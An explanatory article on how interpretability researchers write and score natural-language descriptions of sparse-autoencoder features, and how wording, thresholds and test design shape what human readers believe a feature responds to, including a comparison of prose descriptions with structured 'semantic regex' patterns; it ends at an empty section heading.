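# How the wording of feature descriptions affects what people believe about a model

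## What is a feature description, and what does it mean to understand one?

A feature description is a short text, usually a phrase or a sentence, about the inputs that make one part of a neural network respond. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, produce these descriptions in very large numbers, mostly by having one language model describe another. People then use them to predict how the network will behave. But two people can interpret the same description differently, and both can be wrong about the network.

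### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token, at each layer, as a long list of numbers. The most direct way to study these numbers is to pick one, the output of a single neuron, and collect the texts that make it large. Often these texts have no clear pattern in common. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect that the network represents more patterns than it has neurons, so each pattern corresponds to a combination of neurons, or a direction in the space of neuron values. A *feature* is a neuron or direction that responds to some pattern in the input, and its *activation* is a number measuring how strongly it responds to a given input.

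To find the directions, researchers train a second, smaller network, a *sparse autoencoder*. It takes the list of neuron values x and computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ), and from that x̂ = W_d f + b,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, each column of W_d is that feature's direction, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from the features alone. Training minimises

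‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The squared term penalises bad reconstruction. The other term, a constant λ times the sum of the activations, pushes most activations to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied this to 8 billion samples of activity from a layer of 512 neurons, and focused on a run that produced 4,096 features, all without names.

### How researchers describe a feature and score the result

In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* set out a way to describe neurons automatically. GPT-4 wrote a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and then scored it. More than 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or higher, but the vast majority scored poorly. Later work kept the procedure but mostly applied it to sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. The procedure needs a *subject model* that contains the features, an *explainer model* that writes descriptions and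 an *evaluator model* that scores them. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which proposes replacing free prose with structured patterns, uses these terms.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) run the subject model over 10 million tokens of text and record every activation. For each feature, they choose 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the feature is active, mark the active tokens, and ask the explainer model what the snippets have in common. If they use only the snippets that activate the feature most strongly, the explainer model tends to write a concise, specific description that fits those snippets but misses the feature's weaker activity. Choosing snippets from every tenth of the activation range can instead lead to descriptions too broad to mean much.

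There are several ways to score a description. In *simulation*, the evaluator model uses the description to predict the feature's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. In *detection*, it sees whole snippets and picks those that should activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it sees snippets with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature activates on the marked tokens. Paulo and colleagues prefer detection and fuzzing, which require only yes-or-no answers, because a sparse feature is inactive on almost every token, so most of what there is to predict is whether it is active at all.

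A high score is weaker evidence that a feature description is good than it seems. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, and found that the strongest token was exactly in the middle of most activating snippets. The rule "answer yes if the middle token is marked", which ignores the description, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on activating and on non-activating snippets) of 0.979. Language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, and found no sign that the evaluator models were using the shortcut, though only a few items could have revealed it. On text without the cue, one evaluator's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it had the right description and at 0.013 when it had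 a shuffled one. The descriptions therefore do carry information, but a high score on the usual test doesn't require using it.

### Choosing where a feature starts to fire

A feature can activate weakly or strongly, but a description such as "text in Arabic script" either fits an input or does not. To compare the two, someone has to choose a threshold and count the feature as *firing* when its activation exceeds that threshold. The threshold sets the feature's *decision boundary*, which separates the inputs on which it fires from the rest.

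There is no standard activation threshold. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) counts any activation above zero. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses the median of all positive activations in the autoencoder, and *MetaSAEs* (2026) calibrates a separate threshold for each feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) highlights tokens for the explainer model only when their activation is above 10% of the feature's maximum.

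The choice of activation threshold can decide whether a description looks good. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for which Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens with any activation, 25% of the tokens that barely activated it, and 98% of the tokens with an activation above 5. "Arabic script" is therefore an excellent summary of the feature's firing when the threshold is high. But with a high threshold, the feature also fires on less of the Arabic text. Even at a threshold of zero, it missed several instances of the prefix "al-", where another feature was active instead.

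Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried to remove the problem by forcing every activation to be 0 or 1. Average detection and fuzzing scores improved, but the new autoencoders also had more uninterpretable features that were active on a very large share of tokens. When the researchers weighted features by how often they were active, ordinary autoencoders scored slightly better. The activity that is hard to interpret seems to have moved into those frequently active features. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, instead average over every possible threshold for one of their measures. That works for ranking descriptions, but a person who has to say whether the feature will fire on a particular sentence still needs a single cut-off.

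### A description as a claim about all and only

Once the threshold is fixed, a description becomes a claim that can be true or false. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, who found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident descriptions, read it strictly: the neuron activates on an input if and only if the input belongs to the set that the description denotes. Call that set D, the inputs that the description covers on a careful reading, and let F be the inputs on which the feature fires. The claim is then D = F, and it can fail on either side:

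precision = |D ∩ F| / |D|, the share of predicted firings that are real;

recall = |D ∩ F| / |F|, the share of real firings that the description predicted.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on the three pets. The description "dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67, "animal" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5, and only "pet" scores 1 on both.

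Real descriptions go wrong in the same way. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a feature that Neuronpedia described as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". The feature fired on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". Puri and colleagues report a feature for the idiom "under someone's belt" whose description was just "belt".

Descriptions that are too broad can easily pass tests. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that showing people only strongly activating examples tests only recall, so a broad description such as "animal" would pass. Adding random texts may not expose the error. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong, but a handful of random texts will hardly ever contain "2001", so the score stays perfect. Quirke and colleagues show a similar case in practice,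 where a description about the verb "search" and its variants got a perfect score although one "Search" in a list of book titles did not activate the feature.

Such tests lack *near misses*, inputs that almost fit the description but should not make the feature fire. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds some by choosing examples where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. Han and colleagues have language models write test sentences and revise the description after each result. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) does much the same with competing hypotheses. In a small sample of ten features from a late layer of the model GPT-OSS-20b, Han and colleagues' measure of whether a description can be used to write activating text rose from 0.12 to 0.67.

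### Adding a reader

Let R be the inputs on which a particular reader, after reading the description, expects the feature to fire. The reader *over-generalises* on inputs that are in R but not in F, and *under-generalises* on inputs that are in F but not in R. They understand the description when R is close to D, and understand the feature when R is close to F. A reader who correctly interprets an inaccurate description therefore understands the description but not the feature.

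Write A Δ B for the inputs that belong to exactly one of the sets A and B. Then

|R Δ F| ≤ |R Δ D| + |D Δ F|.

The reader's total error is at most the reading error plus the description's own error. If the reader's answer R differs from the feature F on some input, the description D must differ from one of them, so the input is counted at least once in the sum of the two errors. If R differs from D and D differs from F, the input is counted twice in the sum but not in the total error, because on a yes-or-no question R must then match F. The total error is therefore exactly the sum of the two errors minus twice the number of these inputs.

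An evaluator model also reads the description, and its detection score measures how well its own R matches F. A poor score may therefore come from a bad description or from the evaluator misreading a good one.

The following example uses ten invented texts, with invented activations and an invented reader. The description is "names of musical instruments", and the feature fires when its activation is above 1.

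| Text | Activation | Fires (F) | Covered (D) | Expected (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She tuned the violin. | 8.1 | yes | yes | yes |
| The cello needs a new case. | 7.7 | yes | yes | yes |
| He restrung a guitar. | 6.4 | yes | yes | yes |
| A lute hung on the wall. | 5.2 | yes | yes | no |
| The orchestra sat down. | 1.3 | yes | no | yes |
| He packed his trumpet. | 0.6 | no | yes | yes |
| The drum woke the baby. | 0 | no | yes | yes |
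| She struck the triangle once. | 0 | no | yes | no |
| The choir sang two hymns. | 0 | no | no | yes |
| The train left at noon. | 0 | no | no | no |

The description covers seven texts and the feature fires on four of them, so precision is 4/7, or 0.57. The feature fires on five texts in total, so recall is 4/5, or 0.80. The four errors are three false positives (the trumpet, the drum and the triangle) and one false negative (the orchestra). If the threshold were 0.5, the trumpet would count as a firing, and the same description would have a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.83.

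The reader has never heard of a lute, takes the triangle for a shape, and assumes that orchestras and choirs count. That makes four reading errors. Measured against the feature, the reader also makes four errors, over-generalising to the trumpet, the drum and the choir and under-generalising on the lute. The reader's precision is 0.57 and recall is 0.80, the same as the description's own, so a test that compared only the scores would miss the misreading. The bound was eight, but the total is four because the reader's mistakes about the triangle and the orchestra cancel the description's. Teaching this reader to apply the description perfectly would not reduce the total, because the reader would then get the triangle and the orchestra wrong instead of the lute and the choir.

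Vague wording violates the assumption behind all of this, that a careful reading gives one set D. For example, Huang and colleagues had to decide whether "years between 2000 and 2003" included the end years before they could test it, and they remark that "the explanations often need their own explanations". In conversation, people settle such questions by asking the speaker, but someone reading a finished label from an explainer model can't do that.

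Suppose the invented description had been "musical instruments and the like", and the reader's expectations stayed the same. If we read it narrowly, D contains the same seven texts as before, and the reader has made four reading errors. If we read it broadly, D also includes the orchestra and the choir, precision becomes 5/9, recall becomes 1, and only two reading errors remain, the lute and the triangle. The reader's total error against the feature is four in both cases, because R and F haven't changed. But the wording doesn't determine which D is correct, so we can't tell whether the error about the choir is in the reading or in the description.

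## How can one measure whether a reader has found the boundary?

Researchers can't observe all of a reader's expectations, R, at once, so they have to show the reader particular inputs and collect answers. Most inputs are far from a feature's boundary, and almost everyone is right about those, so what a test can find depends heavily on which inputs it includes. Researchers have mostly used four tasks: rating whether a description fits the feature's strongest examples, predicting whether the feature fires on a new text, writing texts that should or should not make it fire, and rating how plausible a description is.

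### Rating a description against the strongest examples

Perhaps the most common way to evaluate descriptions with people, according to Oikarinen and colleagues, is to show them the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits. If T is the set of those inputs, the description's score is

|D ∩ T| / |T|.

This is the formula for recall, with the strongest activations T in place of all the firings F. It doesn't include inputs outside T, so raters' judgments of those inputs cannot change the score. For example, the description "text" gets a perfect score of 1 for every feature in a language model, because every snippet in T is text. But a sparse feature is inactive on almost all text, so the precision of this description is close to zero.

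Another weakness of the task for studying readers is that the raters know that every input they see activated the neuron, so they never have to say which inputs they would expect not to activate it.

*Intersection over union*, |D ∩ F| / |D ∪ F|, counts both the inputs a description wrongly includes and those it wrongly leaves out. Subtracting it from 1 gives |D Δ F| / |D ∪ F|, the description's errors as a share of all the inputs in either set. For the neuron that fires on pets, "animal" scores 0.5, "dog" 0.67 and "pet" 1. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by damaging correct descriptions, either removing half of the inputs a description covers, to imitate one that is too narrow, or adding inputs, to imitate one that is too broad. A usable metric should fall in both cases. Intersection over union passed, as did F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and correlation over all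 inputs. Recall failed, and so did correlation over a mixture of strongly activating and random inputs, the mixture OpenAI used for its simulation scores.

Asking people about every input is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure the correlation between a neuron's activations and people's judgements of whether a concept appears in each image of a large dataset. They estimated that using three raters per image would cost about $600 for a single neuron and description. A small random sample would cost less, but most concepts are so rare that it might not contain a single instance.

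They therefore chose images with probability proportional to |a × c|, plus a small constant that gives every image some chance. The term a is the neuron's standardised activation on the image, and c is a standardised score from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, for whether the concept is present. To keep the estimate unbiased, they gave less weight to answers about images that were more likely to be chosen. This method reached the same accuracy with about 30 times fewer labels.

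The raters also made mistakes. In a trial with five neurons and clear concepts such as "lizard", they contradicted the dataset's labels about 13% of the time. This error rate is a serious problem for rare concepts. If lizards appear in one image in a thousand, raters will report about 130 lizards per thousand images, of which at most one will be real.

Oikarinen and colleagues accounted for rater error by combining the answers using Bayes's rule. Suppose two of three raters see a lizard in an image. A majority vote would record a lizard. But if lizards are in 1% of images and raters are wrong 13% of the time, the chance that one is there is only 6%. If all three raters see it, the chance is 75%. This method needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy. Together with their other change, it reduced the cost of their full study from $108,000 to $720.

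The raters' mistakes, which are noise when evaluating descriptions, are the data for studying readers. The 13% is a rough estimate of how often people misapply even a one-word description, although some of those mistakes must come from inattention. The Bayesian method assumes that raters err at random, so if most of them think a salamander is a lizard, adding raters will make the wrong answer look more certain.

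### Predicting whether the feature fires

In a prediction task, the reader sees a description and a new text and says whether the feature will fire on the text. Each answer shows whether that text belongs to R. Texts on which the feature fires can expose under-generalisation, and those on which it doesn't can expose over-generalisation, but only if they could fool the reader.

In the invented example about musical instruments, the reader was right about four of the five texts that made the feature fire but only two of the five that didn't, for a score of 60%. If the five negatives had been random sentences like "The train left at noon", the reader would have scored 90% with the same misconceptions.

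The problem gets worse when a feature is rare. Suppose it fires on one text in 10,000, and one text in 1,000 is a near miss that the reader wrongly accepts. In ordinary text, this reader raises ten false alarms for every correct prediction, a precision of 9%. But if the reader is tested on 15 texts that make the feature fire and 15 random texts that don't, the chance that the test includes even one near miss is 1 − 0.999^15, or 1.5%, so the reader will almost always get a perfect score.

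A test made only of near misses can understate how well a reader does on ordinary text. A reader who fails half of them may still do well there if near misses are rare. It seems best to include both kinds of negative, report the results separately, and estimate how common near misses are.

A wrong prediction can come from the description, as with the trumpet, or from the reader, as with the choir. To tell which, the researcher also has to record whether the description, read carefully, covers each text.

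Huang and colleagues' method makes this separation easier, though it tests descriptions without human readers. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that it covers and put each into a sentence. If the neuron did not activate on one of them, the description was too broad. To find descriptions that were too narrow, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered it.

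One neuron, described as responding to reflexive pronouns, activated on "themselves" but not on "herself". Another, supposedly for four-digit years, activated on "1959" but not on "2003". A third, supposedly for colour words, did not activate on "magenta", which would rarely appear in a small random sample of texts. The researchers also removed sentences for which the description was ambiguous. This makes for a fairer test of the description, but a study of readers would benefit from keeping those sentences, because readers are most likely to disagree about them.

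In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also test a description on texts that fall just outside it. A language model writes some prompts that should activate the feature and some "boundary" prompts, which are close in meaning but should not activate it. The researchers measure the fraction of the first group that activates the feature and the fraction of the second that does not. A description passes if both fractions are at least 0.8.

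The first number falls when a description is too broad, as "animal" was for the pets neuron, and the second can fall when the description is too narrow, as "dog" was.

On 100 features, the harmonic mean of the two numbers was 91.4% for the new method and 78.3% for the method of Han and colleagues, which already revises its descriptions after testing them. No people answered the boundary prompts, but the prompts would be useful in a study of readers, because a reader has over-generalised if they expect the feature to fire on a prompt that falls outside the description and doesn't activate the feature.

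Yes-or-no answers also hide uncertainty. A reader who thinks the description leaves a case open has to guess, and the guess looks the same as a firm expectation. Offering "cannot infer" as a third answer avoids this.

### Writing texts and rating plausibility

The reader can also write the test texts, which the researcher then runs through the model to check whether the feature fires. Writing texts requires more than recognising a good example, and it can reveal misconceptions that nobody thought to test for. Boggust, Ren and colleagues used a task of this kind, asking experts to write phrases from semantic regexes and from ordinary descriptions.

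The weakness of asking readers to write texts that make a feature fire is that they tend to write typical examples. Someone who reads "names of musical instruments" is likely to write about a violin or a guitar. If the feature fires on both, the reader appears to understand it, whatever they believe about lutes, triangles or choirs. The share of texts that make the feature fire is a kind of precision, measured only on the cases the reader thought of. It reveals little about recall, because a reader who doesn't know that the feature fires on lutes will not write about one.

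Asking readers for texts that should *not* make the feature fire helps only if the instructions require texts close to the boundary. An unrelated sentence such as "The train left at noon" is a correct answer, but it doesn't show whether the reader knows where the boundary is. It would be more useful to ask for two sentences that differ in one word, with the feature firing on only one of them. The reader then has to decide where the boundary is, and researchers can check that decision against the model's activations.

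People can rate how plausible a description is without predicting anything. Their ratings may show whether they would trust the description, but a fluent, confident sentence could get a high rating and still be wrong about the feature.

Liu and colleagues used a related kind of rating. Two interpretability researchers rated accounts of what 40 features do, such as a feature that responds to words about cats and makes the model more likely to produce affectionate words. The ratings correlated at 0.81 and 0.78 with a language model's scores for the same accounts. Rating quality makes sense here because the question is whether the description of a feature's inputs connects sensibly with the description of its effects. But neither the researchers nor the language model had to predict which new texts the feature would fire on, so their agreement doesn't show whether they would have put its boundary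 in the same place.

### Recent studies with human readers

Three studies from 2026 had people predict activations. Their headline numbers are encouraging, but each study made the task easier than finding a boundary.

In *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026), five medical experts read descriptions of features from a sparse autoencoder trained for medical search. The features respond to whole passages instead of single tokens. The researchers randomly chose 30 of the 60 features with the highest interpretability scores, together with 15 passages that activated the relevant feature and 15 that did not. The experts answered on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes".

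The average of the five experts' answers classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly, with three false negatives and no false positives. The AUROC was 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen activating passage has a 92% chance of having a higher average rating than a randomly chosen non-activating one, counting ties as half.

These results are for a panel, and an individual expert may have done worse, since averaging removes mistakes that the other experts don't share. There were also only 30 passages for 30 features, or about one each, which is far too few to locate any feature's boundary.

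The passages were probably easy as well. The experts' task followed an automated one in which a passage counted as activating if the feature was among its 20 strongest, and as non-activating if the feature was completely inactive. The autoencoder allowed 64 active features per passage, so up to 44 weakly active features per passage, the cases nearest to the boundary, were in neither group. The non-activating passages also did not have to be close to the description. Even for passages like these, zero false positives out of 15 is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

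In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used human readers to check whether GPT-5-mini was a reliable evaluator. For each of 30 features, three annotators each read excerpts that activated the feature, wrote a one-sentence description, and predicted which of 15 new excerpts would activate it. Each annotator made 450 predictions, which matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time on average. The correlation between the human and machine scores averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

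The annotators read their own descriptions, while GPT-5-mini read descriptions by another language model. The study therefore doesn't measure how well people understand a description that someone else wrote, which is the usual situation. The annotators had also seen the original excerpts, so they could rely on details they had left out of their descriptions.

The researchers also told annotators not to interpret the descriptions they were given too specifically, which encourages a broad reading. If most of the negatives are unrelated to the description, a broad reading doesn't hurt annotators' accuracy. In the example the researchers print for GPT-5-mini, the feature responds to words for round shapes, and nine of the 15 excerpts don't mention a shape. Only one excerpt, about the "eleventh round" of a competition, looks like a natural near miss. Anyone who understands the topic of the description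 can reject the nine unrelated excerpts without knowing whether "round" in that sense counts.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) used images as inputs. Participants saw five photographs that strongly activated a feature, each divided into 16 squares, with each square's activation marked as low, medium or high. They wrote what they thought the feature responded to, then predicted the activation in every square of ten more images, five strongly activating and five random. They did this for two features, one for branches and one for water, which took about 25 minutes.

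The researchers kept 16 of the 21 participants, dropping those whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. This makes sense for checking an automated score, but it removes the people who understood least. The remaining participants' predictions correlated with the true activations at an average of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. The Gemma language model did better, with 0.66 and 0.88, even though it worked from written captions of the squares while the participants saw the images.

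The study comes closer than the other two to testing a boundary, since participants had to say where in each image the feature was active. Six of the 20 test images had no activation in any square. The seven of the 16 participants who recognised all or almost all of these had written more detailed descriptions than the others. Perhaps a detailed description helped them see where the feature stops. But participants who were paying closer attention may have both written more and labelled more carefully. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to assign descriptions to participants instead of having them write their own.

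None of the three studies varied the form of the description that people read. In one, experts read a single kind of generated description, and in the other two, people wrote their own. The results show that people can often predict a feature's activity on fairly easy inputs, but the studies can't show whether a longer, vaguer or more exact description would have changed the predictions.

### Can a language model stand in for the reader?

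Having people score hundreds of thousands of descriptions would be impractical, so language models do most of the reading in this field. What we can learn about human readers from their scores depends on whether the test contains the right inputs and whether people would give the same answers.

Huang and colleagues calculated how likely a simulation score is to miss an error in a description. In their example, an imagined neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI calculated each neuron's score from ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. The strongest excerpts contain "2000", so they agree with the description. Only a random excerpt that contains "2001" is likely to expose the error.

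Let p be the share of excerpts in the corpus that contain "2001". One random excerpt lacks it with probability 1 − p, and five independent excerpts all lack it with probability (1 − p)^5. The chance that at least one exposes the error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^5.

If p is 0.001, this is 0.005. In the other 99.5% of cases, the evaluator model can predict every activation correctly, and the half-wrong description gets a perfect score.

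Adding random excerpts is inefficient. With the same p, a researcher would need nearly 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one "2001". If the researcher instead samples from excerpts that the description covers, half of the test items should contain "2001", and five items have a 97% chance of including at least one.

Replacing the language model with a human reader would not have solved this problem if the inputs had stayed the same. A person would also expect the neuron to fire on "2001", and the test would almost never include that input.

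Huang and colleagues found large errors in real descriptions that had passed the simulation test. They took 300 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8 and tested the descriptions on sentences of their own. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1, although a strong correlation was less likely because all 300 neurons had high simulation scores. Still, the score would not have helped someone choose between these descriptions.

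The second question is whether people and language models answer alike. The 97.3% agreement in the study by Jin and colleagues is good evidence that GPT-5-mini can replace their annotators on the kind of excerpts they used, but it doesn't show that the two agree near the boundary. The annotators and GPT-5-mini disagreed on 2.7% of all excerpts. If near misses made up 5% of the excerpts, the two could have disagreed on more than half of the near misses (0.027/0.05 = 54%).

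Agreement between a person and a language model also doesn't show that either is accurate. If both read "year 2000 and 2001" literally, they will agree about "2001" and both be wrong about the neuron. A correlation between scores, such as the 0.74 in the same study, is weaker evidence than agreement on individual answers, because a person who over-generalises and a model that under-generalises can get the same score on a feature while making completely different mistakes.

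The correlation of 0.62 that Chiaburu and colleagues found between human and machine scores is even weaker evidence, because it comes from only 14 images and has a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Gemma also scored higher than people in that study. If the substitute is better at the task than people are, its score will overestimate how well people understand the feature. A researcher who wants to know whether a description works for humans needs an evaluator that makes the mistakes humans make, and nobody selects language models for that.

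A language model can also rank texts correctly and still put the boundary in the wrong place. The model that Bouchacourt and Brison used to predict activations gave a probability of 0.1 or less in 76% of its answers. The test aimed for equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, so at least about half of the activating texts must have received such a low probability. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore make the model appear to under-generalise severely. Bouchacourt and Brison mainly measured correlation, which depends on whether activating texts get higher probabilities than the others and needs no cut-off. Correlation is a reasonable measure of how informative a description is, but it doesn't show where the model puts the boundary.

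The form of the description may affect how well one reader can replace another. Bouchacourt and Brison gave three language models the same texts with three kinds of description. The average correlations between the models' predictions ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 with generated prose descriptions, from 0.42 to 0.71 with lists of characteristic words, and from 0.17 to 0.56 with example snippets, depending on the pair of models and the dataset. If language models differ more from one another when they read examples, they may also differ more from people. So a researcher who has checked an evaluator model against human readers using prose descriptions would need to check it again with examples before using it to compare the two.

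## What happened when experts read two kinds of description of similar accuracy?

To test whether the form of a description matters, Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts different descriptions of the same features. Each expert read ordinary prose for some features and *semantic regexes*, the structured patterns mentioned earlier, for others. On 9 of the 12 features, the experts did as well with the patterns as with prose, or better. That result is too weak to show that the patterns help, but some of the experts' individual mistakes are informative.

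### The same feature in prose and as a pattern

Semantic regexes are modeled on regular expressions, which programmers use to search for strings of characters, but they can also refer to meaning. The table shows the main parts of the language, with the verb "run" as an example.

| Part | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol: an exact string | `[:symbol run:]` | "run", but not "ran" |
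| Lexeme: a word in all its forms | `[:lexeme run:]` | "run", "ran", "running" |
| Field: words related in meaning | `[:field run:]` | "jog", "sprint" |
| Context: a pattern within a topic | `@{:context political:}([:lexeme run:])` | "she ran for office", but not "I run marathons" |
| Sequence: one pattern after another | `[:symbol run:][:lexeme fast:]` | "run fast", "run faster" |

A vertical bar means "or", so `[:symbol run:]|[:symbol walk:]` matches either "run" or "walk". The researchers call this *alternation*. A question mark makes the part before it optional.

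One of the features in Boggust and colleagues' conference slides activates when journalists "cover" a story or a famine. Its prose description is about journalistic verbs for "the act of covering or reporting events or issues, often in a critical context". The semantic regex is

`@{:context journalism:}([:lexeme cover:])`

The pattern requires the word to be a form of "cover" and the text to be about journalism. The prose description is broader, because a careful reading of it also includes "reported" in "She reported the story". It is also less definite, since "often" leaves it unclear whether the feature should activate on friendly coverage. The two descriptions therefore set different boundaries even when read correctly.

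The notation is exact only about some things. As Boggust and colleagues acknowledge, the language doesn't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` includes "Fruit", and the explainer model sometimes writes one version and sometimes lists both. A field is only as exact as the words inside it, so the pattern for a feature that responds to a topic may be little more than a noun phrase in brackets, like `[:field human rights legislation:]`, one of the examples in the explainer model's instructions.

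### The experiment

The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. GPT-4o-mini wrote both kinds of description. For the prose descriptions, the researchers used *max-acts*, a version of Paulo and colleagues' procedure that gives the explainer model the 20 snippets that activate the feature most strongly.

The researchers kept only features for which both descriptions had a detection score above 75%. They then chose 12 by hand, checking that the descriptions were accurate and the features varied. Two features responded to exact strings, one to the forms of a word, three to a category of words, and two to a pattern in a particular context. The other four needed a combination of parts.

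The participants all worked with language models at the researchers' own organisation. In an online survey meant to take about ten minutes, each of them read descriptions of six different features, three in prose and three as semantic regexes. Half started with the prose. Nobody saw the same feature in both formats, so participants couldn't use what they had learned from one description when they read the other. Each comparison is therefore between different people, with about six readers per feature and format.

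For each description, participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one *counterfactual*, which the instructions defined as a phrase that almost matches the description but doesn't. The survey's example was a description of how long prison sentences last. "Sentenced to 30 years in prison" matches it, and "spent four years living in California" is a counterfactual. Participants wrote 425 of the 432 positive phrases requested and 143 of the 144 counterfactuals.

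The researchers then ran the phrases through GPT-2. If a(x) is the feature's activation on phrase x, a participant who wrote positive phrases p₁, p₂ and p₃ and counterfactual c gets the score

max(a(p₁), a(p₂), a(p₃)) − a(c).

A high score means that at least one positive phrase activated the feature much more than the counterfactual did. A score near or below zero means that the participant failed to write phrases that the feature distinguishes. Suppose a participant reads the prose description of the journalism feature and then writes the following phrases. The phrases and activations are invented.

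| Phrase | Participant's intention | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| She covered the trial for a local paper. | should activate | 9.0 |
| Reporters are covering the flood. | should activate | 6.5 |
| The magazine reported on the strike. | should activate | 0.4 |
| He covered the pan with a lid. | should not activate | 0.7 |

The score is 9.0 − 0.7 = 8.3. The participant wrongly believes that "reported" counts, but this doesn't affect the score, because only the best of the three positive phrases matters. Using the average of the three (5.3) would have given a score of 4.6. Boggust and colleagues chose the maximum because the way a model splits text into tokens can lower the activation on an otherwise good example. This is a reasonable precaution, but it raises everyone's scores and hides over-generalisation in the other two phrases.

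An easy counterfactual also raises the score. If the participant had written "The train left at noon" instead of the sentence about the pan, and its activation had been 0, the score would have been 9.0.

For each feature, the researchers compared the average score of people who read the prose with that of people who read the semantic regex. Those who read the semantic regex scored as well or better on nine features, and those who read the prose scored substantially better on two.

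The participants also seemed to find the notation easy. After a short explanation and one example, they generally interpreted the patterns correctly, and they asked more questions about what the prose meant than about the notation. Huang and colleagues had called for formal languages for describing neurons but expected them to require special training. On their slides, Boggust and colleagues conclude that people "easily adopt" structured descriptions. But people who work with language models have probably used regular expressions before, so the finding may not hold for other readers.

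### Four cases where the wording mattered

One feature activated on variants of "expected to". Its prose description also included the claim that the phrase "is frequently used to indicate anticipation or prediction" about future events. One participant wrote the counterfactual "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" and thought the feature would not activate because nobody in that sentence is anticipating anything, but it activated strongly.

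The participant had treated the extra detail as a condition, although "frequently" allows exceptions. This under-generalisation is a fairly sophisticated mistake, since the sentence is an excellent test of whether the feature responds to the phrase or to the idea of anticipation. The semantic regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, doesn't mention anticipation. Participants who read it wrote positive phrases that activated the feature strongly and counterfactuals that didn't activate it. The slides include "She's expecting in November" as a good counterfactual, because it keeps the verb and leaves out "to".

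Another feature activated on times followed by "p.m.". Its prose description was "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format". One participant over-generalised this to any time in the evening and left out "p.m.". The semantic regex was `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`, and everyone who read it included "p.m." in their positive phrases.

In both mistakes, the description contained a string that the feature responds to, but the reader paid attention to its meaning instead. Prose often uses the same words for a string and for its meaning, and quotation marks didn't prevent the mistake about "p.m.". Labelling part of the pattern as a symbol shows that the characters themselves matter. Boggust and colleagues describe a similar advantage for a feature that responds to conjunctions in political text, where the pattern listed "and" and "or".

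Prose did better than a semantic regex for a feature that activated on days of the week in full sentences. The regex was `[:field days of the week:]`, and many participants responded with a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The prose description, "days of the week indicating specific events", led people to write longer phrases, which activated the feature more strongly.

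The people who wrote "Monday" followed the pattern correctly, but the pattern left out the need for a full sentence. The prose left it out too, although it's hard to write about a specific event in one word. The extra detail seems to have helped by changing what people wrote, and it may not have changed what they believed about the feature. Someone who writes "Monday" might also correctly expect "The shop is closed on Monday" to activate the feature. A prediction task that showed every participant both texts could have tested this.

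If any activation above zero counts as firing, "Monday" is a correct answer. It looks poor only because the experiment's score depends on how strongly the feature activates.

The fourth case comes from the researchers' discussion of their method's limits and involved no participants. A feature that activates on famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift, received the description `[:field musician:]`. It doesn't activate strongly on "guitarist", though a reader could reasonably expect it to from that description. The description is ambiguous because a field can contain several kinds of related words. In the researchers' examples, the field for "color" contains particular colours, while the field for "run" contains near-synonyms such as "jog". The field for "musician" could contain people's names, words for kinds of musician, or both. The researchers suggest extending the language so that the explainer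 model could write `[:field musician.name:]`. The ordinary phrase "names of famous musicians" would be just as clear.

### How accurate and how long were the descriptions?

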